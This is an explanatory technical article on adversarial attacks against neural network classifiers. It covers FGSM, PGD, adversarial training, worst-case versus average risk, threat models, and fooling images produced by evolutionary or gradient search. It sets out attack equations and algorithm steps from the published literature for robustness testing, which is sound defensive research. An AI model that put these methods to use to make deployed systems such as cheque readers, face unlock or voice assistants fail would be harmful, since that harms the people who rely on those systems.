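# Worst-case out-of-distribution inputs: how they are crafted to make neural networks fail, and how they differ from ordinary distribution shift

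## What a network learns from its training data, and how it is attacked

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights, which are fitted to examples during training. Neural networks can read handwriting, recognise road signs, screen medical scans and write text. They do well on inputs that resemble their training examples but can fail badly on inputs that don't. Unfamiliar inputs sometimes arise by accident, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner or a new kind of vehicle appears on the road. They can also come from someone searching for an input that makes a particular network fail. This is much harder to defend against than an accidental change, because the person is looking for the worst case.

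### Scores and confidence

A classifier is the easiest network to reason about. An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers and outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each class. In CIFAR-10, a standard research set of small colour photographs in ten classes, each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the classifier takes in 3,072 numbers and outputs ten logits. A language model similarly takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a logit for every token that could come next.

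A last step, the softmax, turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a three-class network produces logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for truck, their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum, 64.7, gives probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. The network labels the picture a cat with 84% confidence, where confidence is the probability of the chosen class. If the cat logit rises from 4 to 6, the confidence rises to 98%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trace many overconfident predictions to the fast growth of the exponential.

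Subtracting 100 from all three logits doesn't change the probabilities, because the softmax depends only on the differences between the logits. The probabilities for cat, dog and truck must add up to one even when the picture shows a teapot. The closest the network can come to "none of these" is to give each class a probability of one third, which requires three equal logits. Ordinary training on cats, dogs and trucks does nothing to produce that result for teapots.

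### What a good test score promises

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's probabilities are on the examples. The reason to expect good behaviour afterwards is an assumption: the training examples and the inputs the network will meet in use are independent draws from the same probability distribution, the training distribution. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, set out what follows. The quantity that matters is the true risk, the expected loss over the whole distribution, which nobody can compute. The quantity available is the empirical risk, the average loss over $n$ examples:

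$$R_{\text{true}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[L(f(X),Y)], \qquad R_{\text{emp}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f(x_i),y_i)$$

With enough examples the empirical risk approaches the true risk, so a network with a low average loss on the sample should also have a low average loss on fresh draws. (In practice researchers check this on held-out test examples, since a network can memorise the ones it trained on.)

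That guarantee applies to average error, not to any particular input, and it barely limits what the network does on inputs that the distribution almost never produces. Suppose one in a billion images that reach a digit reader is a photograph of a chair. The network could label every chair a 3 with 99% confidence, and its error rate would rise by one billionth, which is too little for a test set of normal size to reveal.

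Training does nothing to discourage this either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained only to separate cats from dogs. It may confidently label an airplane as a cat or a dog if the airplane happens to have some feature that separates the two. The other features that distinguish a cat from an airplane were never useful for the training task.

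### Inputs from outside the training distribution

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that the training distribution would produce with negligible probability. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition in earlier work and proposed one for whole distributions in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for methods that detect such inputs. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability lies where the training distribution has practically none.

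Suppose a classifier trained on MNIST, a collection of clean greyscale images of handwritten digits, is given four inputs. The first is a 7 in a new person's handwriting, which is an ordinary draw from the training distribution. The second is a 7 so blurred that nothing in the training set looks like it, though 7 is still the right answer. The third is a photograph of a chair, which has no right answer among the ten digits. The fourth is television static, which has no content and whose pixel statistics are nothing like those of pen strokes.

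The blurred 7 is an example of covariate shift, in which the appearance of the inputs changes but the correct label for any given input does not. The chair is an example of semantic shift, in which the content is new. Formal definitions of semantic shift vary slightly. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a change in the distribution of labels, $P(Y)$, while Tamang and colleagues define it as a change in the relation between input and label, $P(Y \mid X)$, but both definitions are meant to cover new classes. The two shifts can occur separately or together, and *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as independent. For example, a bicycle is new content to a system with no bicycle category, while nightfall changes the appearance of familiar objects.

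Much of the literature reserves the term "OOD" for inputs with new content. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry dog as in-distribution because a good classifier should still label it a dog. That definition suits a benchmark about which inputs to reject, but it is too narrow for studying attacks. Heavy blur also moves an image outside the range covered by the training data, and an attacker can use it, so "OOD" has to include new appearance as well.

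Researchers also sort OOD inputs into near and far. For the digit classifier, handwritten letters would be near-OOD and static would be far-OOD. *COOkeD* (2025) calls data near-OOD if only the content is new, and far-OOD if the appearance is also clearly different. In OpenOOD, the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10 are other photographs of specific objects, and the far-OOD sets include digits, textures and scenery. For ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues could not sort by meaning, so they sorted by how well existing detectors performed. "Near" there means little more than "hard for current methods", so it is unsurprising when a paper reports that ImageNet's near-OOD inputs are hard.

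Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a digit classifier that got only 1.69% of test digits wrong, then tested it on inputs that were not digits and that nobody had optimised to fool it. Its average confidence was 86% on handwritten characters from other alphabets, 87% on greyscale photographs, 91% on Gaussian noise and 83% on uniformly random pixels. Confidence therefore does not fall steadily as inputs get further from the training data, and it depends on the type of noise. These figures were still generally lower than the confidence on correctly labelled digits. The simplest OOD detectors rely on this gap, using a score and a threshold to reject odd inputs.

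### Small changes that flip the label

The first well-known attacks on deep networks stayed as close to ordinary data as they could. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took a correctly classified image $x$, picked a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make the classifier $f$ output it:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

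"Intriguing properties of neural networks" introduced the term adversarial examples for inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. In its experiments, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labeled a range of photographs "ostrich" after an average change of 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). This change is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in a normal digital image.

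In one comparison in the paper, random noise strong enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified. Optimised changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. The direction of a change matters much more than its size, and random sampling almost never finds the directions that cause errors.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple arithmetic explanation. If a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$, an attacker can raise it by moving every value by $\varepsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. Each change adds only a little, but they all raise the score, by $\varepsilon m n$ in total. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, $m = 0.1$ and the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the rise is about 9.6, several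 times what is needed to erase a two-point lead like cat's over dog's. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for the same method to work.

The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel and moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. With $\varepsilon$ set to a quarter of the brightness range, which leaves the digits readable to people, the attack made one digit classifier misclassify 89.4% of images, at an average confidence of 97.6%. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", which introduced the method, compares such classifiers to a Potemkin village, a façade, because they work on naturally occurring data but fail on inputs that are improbable under the data distribution.

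### Projected gradient descent

One big step is a crude way to climb a curved surface. The standard attack takes many small ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent (PGD) the reference method, with this update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

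Here $x$ is the original image, $x^t$ the version after $t$ steps, $y$ the correct label, $\theta$ the weights, $L$ the loss and $\alpha$ the step size. $S$ is the set of permitted changes, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any image outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. The attack is called descent even though it increases the loss, because it is equivalent to descent on the loss with its sign reversed.

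The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which means that no colour value may end up more than 8 brightness levels from where it began. A value that starts at 100 may therefore range from 92 to 108. If it is at 107 after a few steps and its gradient is +0.003, a step of size 2/255 raises it to 109, because only the gradient's sign counts. The projection then returns it to 108. A negative gradient would have lowered it to 105, which is within the range, so the projection would have left it there. All 3,072 values are updated this way at once, and they are also clipped to between 0 and 255.

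Mądry and colleagues used steps of this size, starting from a random point within the budget. They took seven steps in training and twenty in their hardest test. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing framework, still uses the same budget and step size by default, but with 100 steps.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on individual images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks won't find much worse inputs, but, as they acknowledge, it can't rule out an isolated worse point. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that no permitted change can push to a wrong label. Because an attack can miss a change that would do so, it gives an upper estimate of robust accuracy, which a stronger attack can only lower.

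### What the attacker knows and wants

PGD requires the network's weights to compute the gradient. An attack with full access to the weights is a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs. Attacks also differ in their goal. The update above is untargeted, since any wrong label will do. The ostrich examples came from a targeted attack, which aims for a specific label. To make the update targeted, the attacker replaces $y$ with the desired label and steps down the loss instead of up.

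An attacker without the weights can train a substitute network, attack that, and hope the same inputs also fool the target. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen such transfer, even between networks trained on separate halves of the data, but it is inconsistent. One of their small networks misclassified 20.3% of the digits altered to fool another, and none of those altered with larger random noise.

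Mądry and colleagues measured how much the access matters on a hardened CIFAR-10 network that scored 87.3% on unaltered images. Its accuracy under PGD depended on which network supplied the gradients:

| Source of the attack | Steps | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| The network itself (white-box) | 20 | 45.8% |
| A separately trained copy, also hardened | 7 | 64.2% |
| The same design with ordinary training | 7 | 86.0% |

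A tester who tried only the last attack would conclude that the network was almost immune.

### Adversarial training

The hardening was adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked inputs generated afresh as it learns. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the permitted change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing weights that keep the loss low even under that change. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images, then updates the weights on the altered images as if they were ordinary training data.

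A network's robustness depends heavily on the quality of the inner attack used in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on single-step adversarial examples and cut the error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that with large perturbation budgets, a network trained this way can fit the narrow set of images that one step produces and show no robustness to PGD.

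Networks have become more robust since then, but slowly. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reviewed the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores hardened networks with a fixed set of four attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under attack. Its accuracy on unaltered images is 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary classifier. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call robustness to such small perturbations a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved.

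It is a toy problem because of $S$. The budget keeps the attacked image close enough to a real one that the original label still applies, which makes success easy to score. It also means that adversarial training covers only small neighbourhoods around training images, so the min-max objective contains no term for the chair or the static. Real attackers can ignore the budget. For language models there is often no budget at all, because a harmful reply is harmful whatever the prompt was. Rando and colleagues observe that researchers therefore almost always leave the attacker's search unbounded.

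An attacker who can leave the training distribution has many inputs to choose from. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and followed the gradient until a CIFAR-10 network assigned a chosen class more than 90% confidence. By one measure, the resulting images varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, compared with roughly 10 for real photographs of a class. The mismatch was smaller in hardened networks but still very large even in the most robust ones.

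## Deciding what to test: how a crafted worst case differs from ordinary distribution shift

A digit classifier might receive a photograph of a chair because a clerk scanned the wrong sheet, or because someone searched for the chair picture that the network most confidently labels a 3. A tester concerned with accidents wants to know how often the network fails. A tester concerned with deliberate searches needs to know whether anyone can make it fail at all, and a low failure rate is almost no evidence about that.

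### Average loss and largest loss

Write $P$ for the training distribution. When a hospital buys a new scanner, the world supplies a new distribution $Q$, and the quantity of interest is the average loss under it:

$$R_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[L(f(x),y)]$$

An attacker has a set $S$ of inputs that they are able to submit, and picks the one with the largest loss:

$$R_S(f)=\max_{(x,y)\in S} L(f(x),y)$$

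The first formula weights each input by how often it occurs. The second has no weights, so an input counts as much as any other even if $Q$ would almost never produce it.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), describes the two approaches as making an educated guess about future conditions and preparing for the worst. The guess may be wrong, so it comes with no guarantee. Preparing for the worst does provide a guarantee, because a network that can handle the worst member of $S$ can handle all the others. But that guarantee does not extend beyond $S$, and the approach can be unrealistically pessimistic.

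The average and the maximum also have to be measured differently. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a few hundred or a few thousand samples are often enough to estimate an average. Computing the maximum exactly is usually intractable, so a tester has to search for it.

### Between the two: distributionally robust optimisation

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) considers a whole family of distributions and looks for the one with the highest average loss. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf of how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. In most modern versions the family contains every distribution within a stated distance $r$ of a reference distribution, here $P$:

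$$\max_{Q:\; d(Q,P)\le r}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[L(f(x),y)]$$

A hypothetical road-sign classifier gets 2% of signs wrong in clear weather, 10% in rain and 40% in fog. If the training distribution is 80% clear, 15% rain and 5% fog, the average error is 5.1%. If the weather mix can change by moving at most ten percentage points of the images from one condition to another, the worst change moves ten points from clear weather to fog, and the average error rises to 8.9%. An attacker who can submit any foggy sign picks one that the classifier gets wrong, so the error is 100%.

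When $r$ is zero, the family contains only the training distribution, and DRO reduces to the ordinary average loss. At the other extreme, if the family contains every distribution on $S$, the worst one puts all its probability on the input with the highest loss, so the largest average loss equals the largest loss on any one input.

For neural networks, researchers often use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. One version counts only the longest single move. If no move may exceed $\varepsilon$, the worst distribution replaces each image with the worst version of it within $\varepsilon$. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2023) notes that the DRO objective is then the loss that Mądry and colleagues minimise in adversarial training. A small-perturbation attack on a test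 image is therefore a worst-case search in which $S$ is a small ball around that image.

Other versions of the distance cap an average of the changes across images, which gives the attacker more freedom. Suppose one image needs a change of size 1 to cross into a wrong class and another needs a change of size 3. If each change is limited to 2, the attacker can get only the first image misclassified. If the average is limited to 2, the attacker can get both misclassified, because the small change to the first image leaves room for a larger change to the second. Bai and colleagues built attacks that exploit this.

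Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) stress in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that the usual robust accuracy is an average over test images, not a worst-case guarantee. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 75.28%, so it fails on about a quarter of the test images. An attacker who can choose the starting image can pick one of these and succeed every time.

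In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) propose a different compromise, requiring the network to be right on all but a small fraction of the changes in the ball, such as 1%. They consider adversarial training overly conservative because it compensates for a few rare events. Their standard is sensible for sensor noise but offers little protection against an attacker, who will search for the changes that still cause errors.

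### A failure that strikes once in a million

Suppose a network fails on one in a million of the inputs it meets in use, and a tester tries it on 50,000 images, the size of ImageNet's validation set. The expected number of failures is 50,000 × 0.000001 = 0.05, so about 95 in 100 such tests would find none. The tester would need about three million images for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Random testing is impractical for rarer failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in a billion.

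This arithmetic doesn't apply to an attacker who searches for a failing input. An attacker with the weights can follow the gradient towards higher loss, and the number of steps doesn't depend on how rarely that input occurs naturally. Once they find it, they can submit it repeatedly, and a deterministic network will fail every time. The search can still miss an isolated failure if the loss is flat all around it, because the gradient there doesn't point towards the failure.

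Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared crafted perturbations with random ones. Their gradient attack found a small change that fooled ResNet50, a standard ImageNet classifier, on 94.2% of images. They then gave vulnerable images 2,000 random perturbations each, up to ten times as large as the change that had worked. On 97.5% of those images, none of the 2,000 caused an error. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, training networks with random noise greatly reduced their accuracy and left them about as easy to attack.

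Searching for worst-case inputs can be worthwhile even where nobody expects an attacker. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a capable adversary tries to make a system misbehave and can't, that is strong evidence that unforeseen randomness won't make it misbehave either.

### What errors in noise reveal about the nearest failure

A tester can still learn something about the worst case from random noise if the noise is strong enough to cause occasional errors. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) use an exact link between the worst case and errors in random noise that holds when the decision boundary, the surface where two classes tie, is flat.

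Let the boundary lie at distance $d$ from a correctly classified image, and let $u$ be the direction, of length one, that leads straight to it. Add Gaussian noise $\eta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value independently. Movement parallel to the boundary makes no difference, so the noisy image crosses only if the noise carries it further than $d$ in the direction $u$. The component of the noise in that direction, $u\cdot\eta$, is itself Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many colour values the image has. The error rate $p$ is therefore

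$$p=\Pr(u\cdot\eta>d)=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$.

If $\sigma=0.1$ on the brightness scale from 0 to 1 and the error rate is 1%, the boundary is about 0.23 away, because $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33. The typical length of the noise is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of colour values. For a 224 × 224 colour image, $n$ is 150,528 and the length is about 39. The nearest error is therefore nearly 170 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy is. Spread evenly over the image, a change of 0.23 is less than a sixth of one brightness step per colour value. So if the boundary is flat, 99% accuracy in heavy noise implies that some invisible change will cause an error.

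Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers by running PGD from each test image and comparing the distance to the nearest error it found with the predicted distance. The two were close for most images. For one photograph of a panda, noise with $\sigma=0.08$ produced the label "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. But an attack that could target any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. A prediction based on one wrong label can therefore miss a much closer error with a different label.

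Real boundaries are not flat, so the formula can underestimate or overestimate the distance to the nearest error. If the boundary wraps around the image, noise crosses it more often than it would cross a flat one, and the formula gives too short a distance. If the boundary curves away from the image, noise crosses it less often and the estimated distance is too long, which is the dangerous mistake for a tester.

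The formula fails most clearly for the digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues hardened on MNIST. This classifier seems to have learned to push every pixel to black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones. It was far more robust to small attacks than an ordinary classifier, but its accuracy in Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.3$ was only 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary one. The hardened CIFAR-10 network didn't fit the formula either, as its errors were further away than predicted.

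Sutton and colleagues give another reason for doubt. They prove that if the boundary is flat, the chance that random noise causes an error shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. For CIFAR-10 images and noise ten times as long as the distance to the boundary, the formula gives between one and two errors per 100 million noisy copies, so a batch of 2,000 should almost never contain one. Yet in their experiments with pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, noise of that size fooled the network on about 41% of the vulnerable test images. Either the boundaries curve over that distance, or the attack didn't find the shortest path to them.

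Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured this curvature directly on CIFAR-10 networks. The boundary between an image and its adversarial example curved more than the boundary between two test images, and it curved more along the directions that attacks find than along random ones. Treating the boundary as flat is therefore less accurate in the directions that attacks find. Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter, which is hard to reconcile with the hardened network's departure from the noise formula. One possible explanation is that the measurements describe curvature at single points, while the formula depends on the boundary's shape over the whole region that the noise reaches.

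Part of the result holds whatever the shape of the error region. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a classical theorem, implies that if noise causes errors at a rate $p$ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ of an error. With the figures above, that distance is 0.23. This applies to the noisy copies, which are themselves OOD inputs if the noise is heavy, and does not determine how close the clean image is to an error.

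A tester can therefore treat errors in noise as a warning, but can't conclude from their absence that the network is safe. Ford and colleagues calculate that, with $\sigma=0.6$, a flat boundary at a distance of 5 requires an error rate below $10^{-15}$, which is too low to confirm with any practical number of samples.

### Natural, adversarial and crafted inputs compared

Researchers have traditionally treated OOD detection and adversarial robustness as separate problems, according to *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024), a survey of work that combines them. Crafted OOD inputs involve both problems because they lie outside the training distribution and someone has searched for them to make the network fail.

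| | Natural OOD input | Adversarial example | Crafted OOD input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it | Nobody; it arises as the world changes | An attacker, starting from an ordinary input | An attacker, starting from nothing, from noise or from an existing OOD input |
| What limits the choice | What actually happens in the world | A small distance from the starting input | Whatever the attacker is able to submit |
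| What testers measure | Average accuracy, or how often a detector rejects it | The share of test inputs that a search can push to a wrong label | Whether a search succeeds, how often, and at what cost |
| Whether failures recur | As often as the conditions recur | Whenever the attacker submits the altered input again | Whenever the attacker submits the input again |

The same split in measurement appears in language processing. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) report in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* that tests on text from new domains use ordinary measures such as accuracy, while tests of adversarial robustness count successful attacks and the queries they needed.

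Whether a crafted failure keeps recurring depends on whether the attacker or the defender acts last. An attacker who follows a fixed recipe, regardless of the defender's network, produces inputs from a fixed distribution. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the defender can collect samples from that distribution and train on them, so the problem resembles ordinary shift. If the attacker instead runs a new search against each new version of the network, the defender has no fixed distribution to sample from.

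### What counts as failure when there is no right answer

A digit classifier shown television static can only answer with a digit, and no digit is correct, so one could object that its answer isn't an error. The standard definitions don't resolve this, because Gilmer and colleagues equate the attacker's success with a labelling error, and Ford and colleagues assume that every altered image keeps its original label.

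The objection is sound as far as the bare label goes. For a badly blurred 7 it doesn't arise, and a tester can count mistakes as usual. For the static, the tester needs a failure score $F(x)$ that doesn't depend on a correct label, and the attacker's problem becomes

$$\max_{x\in S} F(x)$$

The simplest choice for $F$ is the network's confidence. Unlike a network that gives each digit a probability near 10%, one that labels static a 3 with 99% confidence has failed, because other software may act on that confidence without asking a person. The threshold needs a baseline, because a search that reaches 90% has achieved nothing on a network like Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier, which averaged 91% on plain Gaussian noise.

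An attacker may also want one particular label, in which case $F$ is the probability of that label. Targeting a label matters most when the label triggers an action. A thief with a stolen phone needs its face recognition to accept something as the owner's face, whether or not it looks like a face. Gilmer and colleagues also describe recordings that people can't understand but that voice assistants interpret as commands. A voice assistant should ignore noise with no words in it, so unlocking a door in response is a failure.

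If the system includes an OOD detector, the right answer for static is to reject it, and the system fails if the detector accepts it. It makes sense to count this as a failure only when the classifier's confidence is also high, since an accepted input that gets a low-confidence prediction may do little harm.

Finally, a tester can compare the network with people. Volunteers label the same input, with the option to answer "none of these", and the network fails if it confidently gives a label that they don't. This is slow and costs money, and it works best on inputs where nearly all the volunteers agree. Some check of this kind is hard to avoid when $S$ is very large, because an attacker who may submit anything can always obtain the label 3 by submitting a real 3, and the test must not count that as a failure.

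These criteria can lead to different results for the same image. Suppose an attacker wants a digit classifier to label static as a 3, and it does so with 60% confidence. The attack succeeds if only the label counts, but fails if success requires 90% confidence. A tester who chooses the criterion after seeing the results can report whichever outcome they prefer.

### What to write down before the search starts

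Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim that a defence works is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. They ask that the threat model state the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goals should include a reason to attack the network at all. Gilmer and colleagues observe that someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. Mucsányi and colleagues similarly doubt that an attacker would alter pixels inside a secure system, because an intruder with that access could change the network's answer directly.

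The attacker's capabilities determine $S$. Gilmer and colleagues list five possibilities, from the tightest to the loosest:

- The attacker receives an ordinary input and may change it only in ways that people can't notice.
- The attacker receives an ordinary input and may change it visibly, as long as its content survives. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match can crop the picture, because the viewers don't mind.
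- The attacker may submit anything that looks genuine to a human observer, such as a disguised face that has to get past a guard.
- The attacker may submit anything that carries a required content. Spam has to deliver its advertisement, and malware has to run.
- The attacker may submit anything at all, as with the stolen phone.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018) sorts attacks by what the attacker may submit: a given input with changes people can't notice, a given input with visible changes that preserve its content, any input that doesn't look suspicious, any input that carries the content the attacker needs, or any input at all. The paper found no convincing real case that required the first, which is the closest match to the standard small-perturbation test. Crafted OOD inputs mostly belong to the last three.

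Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows everything about the defence, except for small secrets, such as an encryption key, that the defender can easily replace and an attacker can't extract by submitting queries. This assumption is demanding, but it makes testing efficient because a network that withstands a genuine white-box attack also withstands black-box ones, while the reverse doesn't hold.

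*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds computational effort to the description of an attack. Effort matters particularly in black-box tests. Mucsányi and colleagues calculate that estimating a single gradient for a 200 × 200 colour image, by changing one colour value at a time, takes 120,001 queries. An attack that needs hundreds of such gradients cannot threaten a service that blocks users after a thousand queries.

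For an invented bank that reads the amounts on cheques by machine, the finished threat model might look like this:

| Choice | Entry for the cheque reader |
|---|---|
| Attacker and motive | A customer who wants the machine to read a meaningless mark as a 9 and pay out too much |
| Failure | The reader labels the mark a 9 with at least 99% confidence, the detector accepts it, and at least nine of ten people say it is not a digit |
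| Allowed inputs, $S$ | Any greyscale mark that ink on paper can produce in the bank's scanner |
| Starting point | None; the attacker draws the mark from scratch |
| Knowledge | The weights of the reader, and the detector's score and threshold |
| Effort | 500 attempts, each with 20 random starts of 1,000 gradient steps |
| Order of moves | The bank fixes the reader and the detector, then the attacker designs an attack on both |
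| Result to report | The share of attempts that succeed, next to the failure rate on 500 random marks |

Changing any row changes the meaning of the result. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates across threat models or goals, because those rates measure different risks. The entries also determine what can refute a claim of robustness. If someone later fools the cheque reader with a sticker, the bank learns something useful, but the attack doesn't refute a claim limited to ink on paper.

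## Building inputs from scratch that a network labels with confidence

An attacker who is allowed to submit any input can start from static or a blank image, instead of altering an ordinary image, and change it until the network gives the label they want. The result is called a fooling image if people can't recognise it. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) introduced the term in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They attacked a digit classifier with an error rate of 0.94% on MNIST test images and a version of AlexNet with an error rate of 42.6% on ImageNet.

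### Breeding images by mutation and selection

Their main method, an evolutionary algorithm, needs only the network's outputs, so it can serve as a black-box attack. It makes random changes, or mutations, to stored images and keeps the ones that raise a score, here the probability that the network assigns to a class. The variant they used, MAP-Elites, searches for all the classes at once:

1. Store one champion per class, the image that has so far received the highest probability for that class.
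2. Pick a stored image at random and mutate a copy of it.
3. Run the network on the copy and read off its probability for every class.
4. Wherever the copy beats a class's champion, make it the new champion. Then return to step 2.

An image evolved to be labelled as one kind of lizard can also become the top-scoring image for a related kind. Top-scoring images from the same run often looked alike across related classes. Separate runs produced different images for the same class, so there are evidently many ways to fool one network.

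The results depend heavily on how the algorithm stores an image. Direct encoding stores every pixel value as a separate number. The numbers start as uniform noise, and each number's chance of mutating starts at 10% and halves every 1,000 generations. Images evolved this way look like static.

The alternative is a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour. Its units apply simple functions such as sines and Gaussians. A Gaussian has the same value at equal distances either side of its centre, so applying it to the horizontal coordinate makes the picture symmetrical. A sine makes the picture repeat. Mutating the network can change the whole picture at once. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had already used CPPNs to breed recognisable pictures, and Nguyen and colleagues had hoped theirs would be recognisable too.

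| Network attacked | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| Digits | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

For every digit, direct encoding took fewer than 50 generations to produce static that the classifier labelled as that digit with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet it mostly failed, although it reached 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000 classes. The patterned images did far better. Their median confidence was 88.11%, slightly above the 86.7% that the network gave to real photographs it classified correctly. A confidence threshold that admits half of those photographs would also admit about half of the patterned images.

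Many of the patterned images contain some feature of their class. The "starfish" has orange on blue, the "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons, though it runs from edge to edge as on no real remote. People who know the label can often see where it came from, so testers who ask volunteers whether an image is recognisable shouldn't suggest the label. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the repeated elements, confidence often fell a little, because the extra copies had been adding to the score.

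Confidence was lowest for dogs and cats, which ImageNet divides into many breeds. The network may be harder to fool on these classes because it was trained on more images of them. Or the search may have failed to find an image that scored high for one breed and low for all the similar ones. In that case, low confidence wouldn't show robustness, because the network could still assign a high total probability to dog breeds for a meaningless pattern. A tester can check this by adding up the probabilities of all the breeds.

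### Following the gradient instead

An attacker with the weights can replace random mutation with gradient ascent on the probability $p_k$ of the chosen class:

$$x^{t+1}=x^t+\alpha\,\nabla_x\,p_k(x^t)$$

This resembles a targeted PGD attack, but with no limit on how far the image can move from its starting point. Nguyen and colleagues started from the average ImageNet image plus faint noise and continued until the network's confidence reached 99.99%. The resulting images were mostly unrecognisable. When they also shrank the image slightly towards the average at every step, recognisable features of the classes appeared, and average confidence in the examples they showed was still 98.6%. The appearance of a fooling image therefore depends on the search method as well as the network.

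Goodfellow and colleagues called the evolutionary search overkill, except perhaps on ImageNet. They drew Gaussian noise and took a single gradient step towards a chosen CIFAR-10 class. The network then gave that class at least 50% confidence 75.3% of the time, averaged over the ten classes. The method succeeded least often for airplane, at 24.7%, so an attacker would need about four attempts for that class.

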